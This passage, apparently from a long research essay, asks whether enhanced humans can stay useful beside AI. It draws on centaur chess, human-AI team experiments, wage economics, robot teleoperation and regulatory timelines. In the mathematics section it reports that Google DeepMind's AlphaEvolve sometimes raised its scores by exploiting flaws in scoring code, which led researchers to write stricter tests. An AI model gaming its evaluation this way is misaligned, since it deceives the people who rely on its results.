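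Kasparov concluded that skill in directing the programs could make up for being weaker at chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 analysis by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues that supports him. Once players had strong engines, their own chess ability predicted their results less well, and skill in choosing and tuning the engines mattered more. This is a problem for enhancement, because a drug that made freestyle players better at chess would have improved a skill that had become less important.

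Teams were probably stronger than engines alone in those years, though the evidence depends on the measure. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to grade games from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that engine's moves. On two measures of average error, which account for how bad each mistake was, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places. Some of the engine-only games allowed more thinking time, which may explain the difference.

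The engines then improved much faster than the people. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov* (2010), the mathematician Timothy Chow wrote that what a human can contribute "keeps shrinking". In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that a person could still notice where two programs disagreed and make both look deeper, steer the search away from pointless lines, manage the clock, and set traps in the opening. All this takes time, and some players thought that people no longer helped in 90-minute games but still did when they had a day for each move.

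Results from the following year suggest that those players had dismissed the human contribution a little early. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives scores from a 30-player tournament that Nickel directed, with about 90 minutes a game. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5. The teams had played White, who moves first, more often. Allowing for that, they scored about 54 per cent, a lead that could easily be luck over 96 games. One private engine on powerful hardware had drawn level with the teams. A team won the event, according to *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014), but 25 of the 30 entrants usually played as teams.

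In 2017 an engine playing without human help won the last big freestyle chess event, and players argued about what that proved. Nobody seems to have compared the same engines on the same hardware with and without a person. The best estimate is that human help stopped improving results in games of a few hours sometime between 2013 and 2017.

They lasted longer in correspondence chess, where a game can take two years and the rules allow engines. In the world championship final that ended in 2022, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. One player lost 13 of the other 17. Jon Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he says that his long-term plans were "human inspired and directed" and that computers only checked them. But in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*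 (2023), he admits that one of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error and that strong events now regularly end without a win. His main example of human planning from that final, a four-step manoeuvre that took dozens of moves, ended in a draw.

People had also helped by choosing which chess engine to trust when two disagreed. By 2024 a program was doing that too, as Cowen noted in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024).

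A simulation suggests why the human contribution disappeared. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired Maia, a chess program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, a self-taught one. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. When the partners were of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40 per cent against a fixed opponent, Leela alone scored 35 per cent, and the pair scored 54 per cent with the best manager. That manager had little chess knowledge but had learned from thousands of games which partner to trust in which kind of position. The benefit of pairing shrank and then disappeared as Shoresh and Loewenstein used stronger versions of Leela.

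The weaker partner could still improve the pair's play. An "oracle" manager, which could play out the rest of the game against a copy of the opponent before choosing a move, made large gains even with very unequal pairs. It seldom chose the weaker partner's move, but those few choices mattered a great deal, and no real manager could identify them.

Chess may exaggerate how completely AI will replace people in other work. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, and once an engine always draws nobody can improve on it, whereas a medical treatment or a bridge design can usually get better. The goal in chess is also fixed, so nobody has to decide what counts as winning. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that people can become a source of errors in choosing moves but remain useful for setting objectives, selecting tools and handling exceptions. They also describe an experiment by Lisa Schut and colleagues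 (2025) in which people gained intellectual relevance from a machine that didn't need them. Four grandmasters studied ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a self-taught program, and then solved more positions by themselves.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from just over 100 experiments on many kinds of work, using methods they had registered in advance. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

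The average combines gains on tasks where people were better than the AI with losses on tasks where the AI was better. For example, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and an AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team only 69 per cent. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

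Comparing a team with the better of its two partners is slightly unfair to the team, because every measurement involves some luck and the partner that scores higher has, on average, had more good luck. With 50 people in each condition, this bias would produce an apparent loss of at most about 0.08 standard deviations, so it can't explain the whole loss of 0.23.

Nearly all of the AI systems in that analysis predate today's language models. The same researchers have since repeated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for experiments and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that included an AI working alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was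 better. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better on both comparisons.

The new analysis is less reliable than its size suggests. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and studies that test an AI alone may differ from those that don't. Peer review also takes time, so many of the models were out of date when the results appeared. Newer models are generally stronger, and teams did worst where the AI was stronger, so the loss is probably larger today unless people have learned to intervene less.

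### Why good corrections become rare

The division between gains and losses follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI answers correctly with probability a, and a person reviews each answer. The person corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share r of the right ones by overruling them. The team's accuracy is then

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

and the person helps only if

c/r > a/(1 − a)

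The right side rises very quickly as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. The table compares an ordinary reviewer, who corrects half the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the correct answers, with a much better one, who corrects 80 per cent and spoils only 1 per cent.

| AI alone | c/r needed to help | With the ordinary reviewer | With the better reviewer |
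|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 9 | 90.5% | 97.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.6% | 98.8% |

The ordinary reviewer is valuable beside a mediocre AI, barely useful beside one that is 90 per cent accurate, and harmful beside one that is 99 per cent accurate. Someone enhanced enough to become the better reviewer would stay useful for much longer as the AI improved, which is the best case for enhancement in this model. But even that person would make a 99 per cent accurate AI slightly worse. A sensible reviewer would therefore overrule the AI less often, and so do less harm but also contribute less.

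### Medicine, forecasting and mathematics

In medicine, what a person knows doesn't always reach the AI. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. They often left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion. A faster connection to the AI would not have helped, because they didn't know which details mattered. These models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions.

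Dividing the work between people and AI has gone better. A Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening or to screening with AI. The software sorted scans by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In results published in 2025, radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent less reading. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that the AI helped radiologists but can't establish that the two together do better than the AI alone.

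Forecasters can average their predictions with an AI's instead of choosing between them, which makes it easier for a weaker partner to help. Say the person's typical error is twice the AI's and the two make unrelated mistakes. Giving the person's forecast a weight of one fifth reduces the typical error to 11 per cent below the AI's own. In general, the person improves the average only if

correlation between the errors < AI's typical error / person's typical error

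The limit here is 0.5. If the AI's typical error falls to a tenth of the person's, the limit is 0.1, and the correlation between the errors of two forecasters who read the same news will probably be higher than that.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) asked 991 people to make forecasts with help from a language model. Those with the stronger model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no forecasts. Even an assistant told to be overconfident improved accuracy. This is again augmentation, and the stronger model was two or three generations behind those of late 2026.

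Mathematics is unusual because software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A person only has to make sure that the formal theorem is the one they meant. In November 2025 Terence Tao and three other researchers described trying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 mathematical problems. It sometimes got high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring code, so they wrote stricter tests. The mathematicians chose the problems and defined success, as Licklider expected people would, while the machine did most of the searching. A high score on FrontierMath doesn't measure that human contribution, because the benchmark supplies the problems.

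### Software and the queue for review

Early evidence on whether AI helps programmers was discouraging. In 2025 METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. By February 2026 METR thought that developers had probably become faster with AI, but the gain was hard to measure because some avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without it.

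Now that AI writes code faster, the delay has moved to the people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes this problem at a company under a "2x" mandate. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported a similar pattern in 2025. Developers in teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, but review times rose by 91 per cent. If AI agents produce ten changes an hour and reviewers can read eight, the backlog grows by two every hour, and faster agents would only make it grow faster.

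A slow reviewer might still be necessary, and OpenAI's own records suggest that people often are. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. This agrees with the mixed results Kirgis and colleagues got from research agents.

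OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help. A researcher might step in to rescue a stuck agent, or because they changed their mind about a graph. An AI classifier also judged which tasks had succeeded. Still, these are real tasks at a company with a strong incentive to automate them, so they are better evidence about current work than most laboratory experiments.

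### The bottleneck calculation

Take a job that used to need 100 hours, and suppose an AI now does 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster while a person does the remaining ten at the old speed. The job takes 10.9 hours, so it runs about nine times faster. If the person doubles in speed, it takes 5.9 hours and runs 17 times faster. If the AI can do the person's part as well, the whole job takes one hour and runs 100 times faster. The general formula is

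speed-up = 1 / (h/k + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the person's share of the original work, k is how many times faster the person becomes, and s is how many times faster the AI does its part. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers in 1967.

| AI's speed on its part | Speed-up with an ordinary person | With a person twice as fast | With no person |
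|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 10× | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 100× | 9.2 | 17 | 100 |
| 1,000× | 9.9 | 20 | 1,000 |

The middle columns are a good argument for enhancement. Doubling the speed of a person who does a tenth of the work raises overall speed by only 5 per cent when the AI works at the same speed as the person, but by 85 per cent when the AI is 100 times faster, because the person's part then takes 92 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, a faster AI hardly helps unless the person speeds up too. OpenAI likewise says that the least automatable tasks will become the important bottlenecks.

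The case for removing the person is even stronger in the last column. An enhanced person would have to work 100 times faster to keep up, and none of the methods so far comes close to doubling a person's speed. Stimulants mostly make healthy people persist for longer. An implant only lets the person give instructions faster. If giving instructions takes one of the person's ten hours, an instantaneous link raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 10.1 times. Strong amplification might let people judge and decide much faster, but nobody has achieved it.

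AI developers can also shrink the person's share. If the AI learns to do nine of the person's ten hours, the job takes two hours and runs 50 times faster, about three times the benefit of doubling the person's speed. And where the remaining work can be divided, as code review usually can, an employer could double its speed by hiring a second person. Enhancement has an advantage over hiring only for work that has to happen in one mind, such as finding the central idea of a proof or holding a whole design in view. This is the kind of work TsviBT has in mind for his geniuses. (Whether people could still earn a wage at tasks an AI does better is a separate question about comparative advantage.)

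### When errors are expensive or someone must answer for them

Speed isn't worth much if the results are wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of jobs fail when the ordinary person works with the AI, and 5 per cent fail when the AI works alone. In the 100 hours that one job used to take, the team completes about nine jobs and the AI alone completes 100. If a good job earns £1,000, the AI alone makes more money as long as a failure costs less than about £17,500. If a failure costs £20,000, the team earns around £7,200 while the AI alone loses £5,000. The firm would therefore drop the person for advertising copy but keep one for bridges, provided that the person reduces the failure rate, which gets harder as the AI improves.

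Accountability can keep a person involved even when they don't improve the AI's results. Patients may want a doctor who can explain a decision and lose her licence over it, and the law may require an engineer's signature on a bridge design.

Suppose the AI designs the whole bridge in one hour. If the engineer takes ten hours to check it properly, the job is done only nine times faster than before. If she takes a minute to sign without reading, it is done 98 times faster, so the firm has a strong incentive to let her. With an enhanced engineer who could check the design properly in an hour, the job would be done 50 times faster. Compared with signing unread, proper checking would then halve the firm's speed instead of cutting it by about 90 per cent, so a regulator could more easily insist on it. A firm that wants only the signature would have no reason to pay for the enhancement.

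## Will employers keep paying for human operators?

According to the theory of comparative advantage, a person who is worse than an AI at every task can still earn a wage. Supporters of telepresence need something like this to be true, because the robot's own software is learning to do the remote operator's work.

### Why a worse doctor can still have patients

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing power that can run either an AI doctor or an AI engineer for an hour. The table uses his figures, except for the human's $10 as an engineer, which is added to complete the example.

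| Value of an hour's work | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| As a doctor | $1,000 | $200 |
| As an engineer | $2,000 | $10 |

Together they produce $1,010 if the AI sees patients and the human does engineering, and $2,200 if they swap. The AI is five times better at medicine, but it gives up $2,000 of engineering for every hour it spends on patients, so the human sees the patients and can charge up to $200. Smith thinks people might even earn more than they do now, because a society that AI had made very rich could easily afford $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

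The example assumes that only one hour of AI time is available. Suppose the hospital can rent computing power for a second AI at $50 an hour. That AI does the work of five human doctors, so the hospital would pay the human doctor at most $10 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but she can't live on that wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any level of wages or number of jobs. A commenter on *What about the horses* estimates that it takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce a human worker, and about 20 minutes to start another AI worker. Spread over a career of 80,000 hours, the $300,000 comes to $3.75 an hour, before the worker pays for food or rent.

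Smith replies that nobody would rent out computing power for $50 if it could earn $2,000 elsewhere. He expects AI to make society richer, which would increase demand for AI's best uses and keep computing power expensive. In a 2026 repost he stresses that this protects people only if something limits AI but not them, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy or land would limit people too. Cars replaced horses in cities partly because they made better use of the land and labour that horses required. Smith therefore favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use.

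### The cost of the machine caps the wage

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all the work people do and computing power kept growing. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, finds that a worker can earn at most

wage = A × C

where A is the price of a unit of computing power and C is the amount needed to replicate the most demanding work that person can do. If a worker asked for more, the employer would use computers instead.

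Smith expects the value of computing power to keep rising, but in Restrepo's model it settles at a fixed level, because once AI can do all the essential work, each extra unit of computing power adds the same amount to output. Wages in the model then stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

Dividing the essential work between people and AI wouldn't prevent this. If AI built robots and only people repaired them, the number of robots would grow every year while the number of repairers stayed the same, until most robots were broken. The owners would do better to move some computing power into repairs, where it would compete with the people.

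The cap could still be high. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. In 2025 a chip that performs about 10^15 rented for around $2 an hour, so matching a brain would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. All the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second, which by the same estimates equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This is the best support for Smith's view that computing power is scarce. But software doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to stack bottles, and some recent robot models run on a single gaming graphics card.

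The cap on wages is especially low for remote operators. Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour to own and the software to run it costs another $1. A hotel cleaner who works in person costs less than the robot and software together at any wage below $6. A remote cleaner needs the robot too, so she replaces only the software and has to charge less than $1. This assumes that the software cleans as well as she does, which it doesn't yet.

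*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives manual workers more hope. Moravec's paradox is that seeing and moving, which people find easy, take a lot of computing, while arithmetic takes very little. If physical work needs enough computing power, people could keep doing it for a long time even as the economy grows. Remote operators would benefit only if the main expense is controlling the robot. If the difficulty is building good robot hands, a remote operator can't do the job either.

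### Wages could fall before AI can do everything

Restrepo's result describes the end of the process. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate the path wages might take to that point. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) Korinek and Suh treat all work as a set of tasks that the economy needs in combination, and assume machines take over the simplest first.

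| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

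Automation affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of tasks that only people can do. It also pushes more people into those tasks. Wages hold up as long as the automated share of tasks stays below

K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of machinery and L is the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same work. The simulations start with 4.6 units of machinery and one of labour, which puts the limit at 82 per cent, and 61 per cent of tasks already automated. Building more machines raises the limit, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

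After a collapse, employers pay a person the same as they would pay for a machine that could replace them. With the model's starting figures, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from 1.40 to 0.5, which is also what a worker would earn in the model if there were no machines.

This helps reconcile the collapse with the most optimistic part of Restrepo's paper, a proof that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But he compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, so the proof doesn't rule out a large fall from today's wages. He also says the proof fails if people in the zone have to compete with AI for other scarce resources. Barnett (2025) warns in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall too low to live on.

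Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", which society keeps for people by choice, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. Restrepo expects hospitality and live performance to survive too, but at wages below the cap. He argues that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, because few parents would refuse a sick child the best AI doctor. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where parents want the child to recover, but less so for the Tokyo café whose disabled staff serve through robots, because customers go there to meet the staff and more computing power can't substitute for that.

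### How operators train their replacements

Software can learn an operator's job from recordings of the operator doing it. This is called imitation learning, and it usually works as follows:

1. An operator does a task through the robot, such as folding a shirt. Many times a second, a computer saves the camera images and joint positions together with the operator's command. At 50 records a second, an hour of work produces 180,000 examples.
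2. Engineers train a neural network to predict the operator's command from the images and joint positions.
3. The network controls the robot by itself. Small errors lead it into situations that the operator never got into, so it has no examples of how to get out.
4. An operator watches, takes over when something goes wrong and shows the robot how to recover. Engineers add these corrections to the recordings and train the network again.

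The last step matters because errors build up. Suppose a task takes 500 moves, and the robot has a one in 1,000 chance of getting lost at each move. If it can't recover, it will be lost for more than 100 moves in an average attempt. If it recovers at once, the average is half a move. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell showed how training a system on an expert's responses to its own mistakes limits this build-up. An operator who rescues stuck robots therefore produces the recordings engineers need to make rescues rarer.

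The amount of data required varies widely. For RT-1, a model that Google published in 2022, operators recorded about 130,000 attempts on 13 robots over 17 months. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time on instructions it had trained on and 76 per cent on new ones. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues needed only about ten minutes of recordings per task to train a two-armed robot to do delicate jobs, such as inserting a battery, with 80 to 90 per cent success, but each network learned only one task in one place.

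Unfamiliar homes are a harder test. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, which could tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. That data included material from other robots and the web, and about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes. One operator could record 400 hours in ten working weeks. That November the company added operators' corrections and the robot's own practice to the training, which more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The company ran these tests itself, and a robot that fails one time in ten still needs a person to step in.

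Engineers can also collect training examples without a remote operator. In 2024 Cheng Chi and colleagues trained robots on recordings of people using hand-held grippers with cameras attached. This is cheaper than having someone drive a robot, so remote operators may lose even the work of producing training data.

### How many machines one person supervises

The number of machines each remote worker oversees varies widely. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that each operator in Colombia could handle up to three Kiwibot delivery robots on the Berkeley campus, sending directions every five to ten seconds. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless cars, though they have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress. Cruise, an American robotaxi company that has since closed, said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every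 15 to 20 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

| Machines | Year | Machines per person on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot delivery robots | 2019 | Up to 3 |
| Chinese driverless cars, under the old rule | Before the rule changed | About 3 |
| Cruise robotaxis | 2023 | 15 to 20 |
| Japanese shelf-stocking robots | 2025 | About 21 shops (estimate) |
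| Waymo robotaxis | 2026 | About 43 |

The shop figure assumes that the 60 people in Manila each work 40 hours a week and cover the shops around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes 4.2 people. About 14 would therefore be on duty for 300 shops, or one for every 21. That fits the report that operators take control 4 per cent of the time. If every robot needed help for 4 per cent of the day, one person could serve at most 25, and fewer in practice because some robots would get stuck at the same time.

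The table covers different kinds of work. A Kiwibot operator steered almost continuously, while Waymo's assistants don't watch particular cars and usually spend only seconds on a request. Waymo's figures are 4 million miles and 400,000 rides a week, which works out to about 340 miles and 34 rides an hour for each assistant on duty.

Individual driverless car companies seem to need less remote human help over time. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that most questions are resolved before an assistant answers. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote assistance in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These figures are shares of requests, so they don't show how far the total fell.

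Outsiders can't check these trends. Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo also treats its exact staffing ratio as a trade secret, so the figure of 43 vehicles per worker is only its fleet size divided by its staff.

### From one machine each to forty

Suppose a company starts with 1,000 machines and an operator for each. Its software improves until one person can look after 40, and lower costs let the fleet grow tenfold.

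| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Machines per operator | 1 | 40 |
| Operators on duty | 1,000 | 250 |
| Employees needed for round-the-clock cover | 4,200 | 1,050 |
| Operator's pay per machine-hour, at $20 an hour | $20 | $0.50 |

Three quarters of the jobs disappear even though the business grows tenfold. The fleet would have to grow fortyfold to keep them all.

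The last row weakens the case for sending the work abroad. Hiring operators at $2 an hour would save the company $18 per machine-hour at the start but only 45 cents at the end. Richard Baldwin's prediction that people in poor countries will clean hotels in rich ones relies on the wage gap. That gap matters most while each robot needs its own operator, which is also when the robots are slowest and most expensive to run. Once the robots work well, the company needs few operators, so their wages matter less.

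Waymo's staffing already looks like the right-hand column. A taxi driver who gave two rides an hour for 40 hours a week would give 80, so 400,000 rides a week would take 5,000 drivers. Waymo needs roughly 300 people to cover its 70 posts. Waymo says it creates far more jobs for mechanics, electricians and depot staff, but they have to work where the cars are.

### Pay and conditions

Rest of World reported in 2025 that the operators in Manila earned between $250 and $315 a month. For full-time work, that is less than $2 an hour and under a quarter of Tokyo's minimum wage. Kiwibot's operators in Colombia also earned less than $2 an hour, which was above the local minimum wage.

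Companies have paid people much more to record training data in the United States. In 2024 Tesla advertised pay of $25.25 to $48 an hour for people to wear a motion-capture suit and headset to help train its humanoid robot. The job involved walking for more than seven hours a day. Tesla needed people on site with the right equipment and body size, so it couldn't hire wherever wages were lowest.

Markey didn't ask about pay, but the companies described their staff's working hours. Remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, work 12-hour day or night shifts, with three or four days off a week. They are employees and can receive bonuses and shares. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo uses contractors to hire its assistants in the Philippines, and the assistants must have good English and a local driving licence. About 45 per cent of Waymo's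 assistants take a random drug and alcohol test every three months, and anyone who makes a mistake has to retrain before returning to work.

Some of the better jobs go to people whose old work is disappearing. Aurora has retrained some of its vehicle operators, who held commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. Waymo keeps its most complex cases, such as collisions and contact with the police, for a specialist team in the United States.

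### A temporary job or a lasting one?

Motional says that plans its remote staff have reviewed become "high-confidence training data intended to reduce the need for assistance over time". The next version of Japan's shelf-stocking robots should also need help from Manila less often. On this reading, operators' jobs are temporary because recordings of their work will be used to train machines to replace them.

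The other reading is that large fleets will always produce some cases the software hasn't learned. The number of staff depends on

operators on duty = miles per hour × requests per mile × hours per request

where miles per hour is the distance the whole fleet covers in an hour. If the distance doubles each year and requests per mile halve, the number of operators stays the same. Remote operation could then last for decades, but as a small occupation that doesn't grow with the industry.

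*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason why demand for human operators might rise. In reply to Restrepo, it argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI does, because unchecked AI work can look useful while causing damage. Someone who approves a robot's plan does this kind of verification. Motional's staff also check plans, but the company uses their checks as training data. Verification therefore protects a job only if the employer can't learn to automate it or isn't legally allowed to.

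Liability could provide that protection, though human help doesn't always make a system safer. American investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Waymo could train its assistants better or make its cars rely on them less. Markey's office favors better training and plans a bill to set standards for operators' qualifications and location.

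Politicians are also trying to keep these jobs in the United States. Representative Buddy Carter's office (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation to investigate foreign remote operators. If this led to a ban, it would protect American operators from cheaper competitors in Manila but not from being replaced by software. It would also end the free market in manual skill that Minsky hoped telepresence would create.

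The evidence so far favours the first reading for routine help, which companies are already automating. The second looks right for emergencies, where mistakes are expensive and customers or regulators want a person to be accountable. That leaves work for some people, but far fewer than Minsky or Baldwin had in mind.

### What an enhanced operator could charge for

An operator who could supervise 80 machines instead of 40 would be worth at most twice the normal wage, because the company could hire a second ordinary operator instead. An implant would probably add much less. Suppose an operator spends 15 seconds understanding each request and five seconds entering the answer. An implant that made entry instantaneous would let the operator handle a third more requests. At a wage of $20 an hour, that would be worth up to $6.67 an hour, or about $13,000 a year, and only if enough requests came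 in to fill the time saved. Software that suggested an answer for the operator to approve could save most of those five seconds without surgery.

Better judgement could be worth more. Suppose an operator handles 20 requests an hour and makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, at an average cost of $50,000. Those mistakes cost the company $100 an hour, five times the operator's wage. An operator who made half as many would save the company $50 an hour and could ask for a large part of that. A stimulant that kept a night-shift worker alert might prevent some of these mistakes, but so might shorter shifts and more breaks.

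Enhanced workers couldn't charge extra where the employer only needs a person's signature or where customers just want to talk to someone. They would also lose their advantage over other workers if everyone had the same enhancement. Each time they solved a hard case through a robot, they would leave a recording of how they did it. They might be better off charging for the recordings than for their hours, though few operators can demand that.

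Someone with strong amplification would probably not work as an operator. Restrepo's cap would be highest for them, because replicating their work would take the most computing power. Korinek and Suh describe a similar outcome when workers differ in skill. A shrinking group of "superstars" earns ever-growing wages, while automation devalues most other people's work.

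## Can enhancement arrive in time, and who would control it?

People with strong amplification would earn the most in these economic models, but none exist yet. Producing them could take decades, while AI systems keep improving. Implants and drugs could come sooner, but they would need approval from regulators who usually review treatments for sick people.

### When a healthy person could get an implant

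Neuralink can now recruit people with ALS for LINK, its pivotal trial. If the trial goes well, Engadget reports, the company may apply to run more advanced trials before it can sell the device. Two earlier implants suggest how long approval takes. Inspire Medical Systems began the pivotal trial of a nerve stimulator for sleep apnoea in late 2010 and received FDA approval in April 2014. NeuroPace began its pivotal trial of a brain implant for epilepsy in late 2005 and received approval in November 2013. At those speeds, the FDA would approve Neuralink's implant for some patients between 2030 and 2034.

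An American surgeon could then legally put the implant in a healthy person, because doctors may use an approved device "off-label", for purposes the FDA hasn't reviewed. Neuralink would need new trials before it could advertise or openly sell the implant to healthy people. Botox went through both stages. The FDA approved it for disorders of the eye muscles in December 1989 and for frown lines in April 2002. A similar 12-year gap would put an implant for healthy buyers between 2042 and 2046. That is probably optimistic, since Botox wears off in a few months and doesn't involve brain surgery.

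Early buyers might not get much for their money. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, expect the first enhancement implants to perform mundane tasks such as controlling phone apps. An ability like memory depends on many parts of the brain, so there is no obvious single group of neurons to stimulate.

### Drugs for people who aren't ill

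Drug regulators mostly approve treatments for disorders. American law doesn't require a disorder, and the FDA has approved contraceptives for healthy women. Regulators can judge a contraceptive by whether it prevents pregnancy, but they have no agreed measure of how much a drug should improve a healthy person's thinking to justify its side effects.

Companies can get around this by finding a disorder that resembles a problem healthy people have. The FDA approved modafinil for narcolepsy in 1998. In 2004 it approved the drug for shift-work sleep disorder, excessive sleepiness in people who work at night. Other tired people can then get it off-label.

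A new drug takes about eight years on average to go from its first human trial to American approval, according to a 2016 study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues. No drug that improves reasoning is ready for trials, but if one entered them in 2027, doctors could prescribe it from about 2035.

### Waiting for children to grow up

Genetic changes before birth would take the longest. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop strong methods within five or ten years. A commenter on *New cause area* says the children would then need 20 to 25 years to become researchers. TsviBT prefers a figure of 15 to 20, because John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. If work began now and pregnancy added most of a year, the first enhanced researchers would arrive between 2052 and 2062 by the commenter's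 figures, or about five years earlier by TsviBT's.

This assumes that parents use the strongest methods immediately. One reader expects scientists to make small changes first, wait until those children are healthy adults, and then try larger changes in a second generation, which the reader guessed would take about 50 years. A former enhancement researcher, commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, doubts there is time for even one generation.

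Law adds another delay. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials that would create a pregnancy from a deliberately edited embryo. Choosing among unedited embryos is legal in the United States, but it offers much smaller gains.

### Two forecasts of AI

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group estimates that real progress has been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group forecasts that one would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

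The group also extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up is now u, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the time until it reaches the level U of an automated coder is

t = d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts u at 2, U at 20 and d at five months. These values give 21 months, or spring 2028. His lower bound for u, 1.04, gives 44 months, or spring 2030. The value of u is hard to estimate because much of the evidence comes from surveys of AI companies' own staff, and developers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

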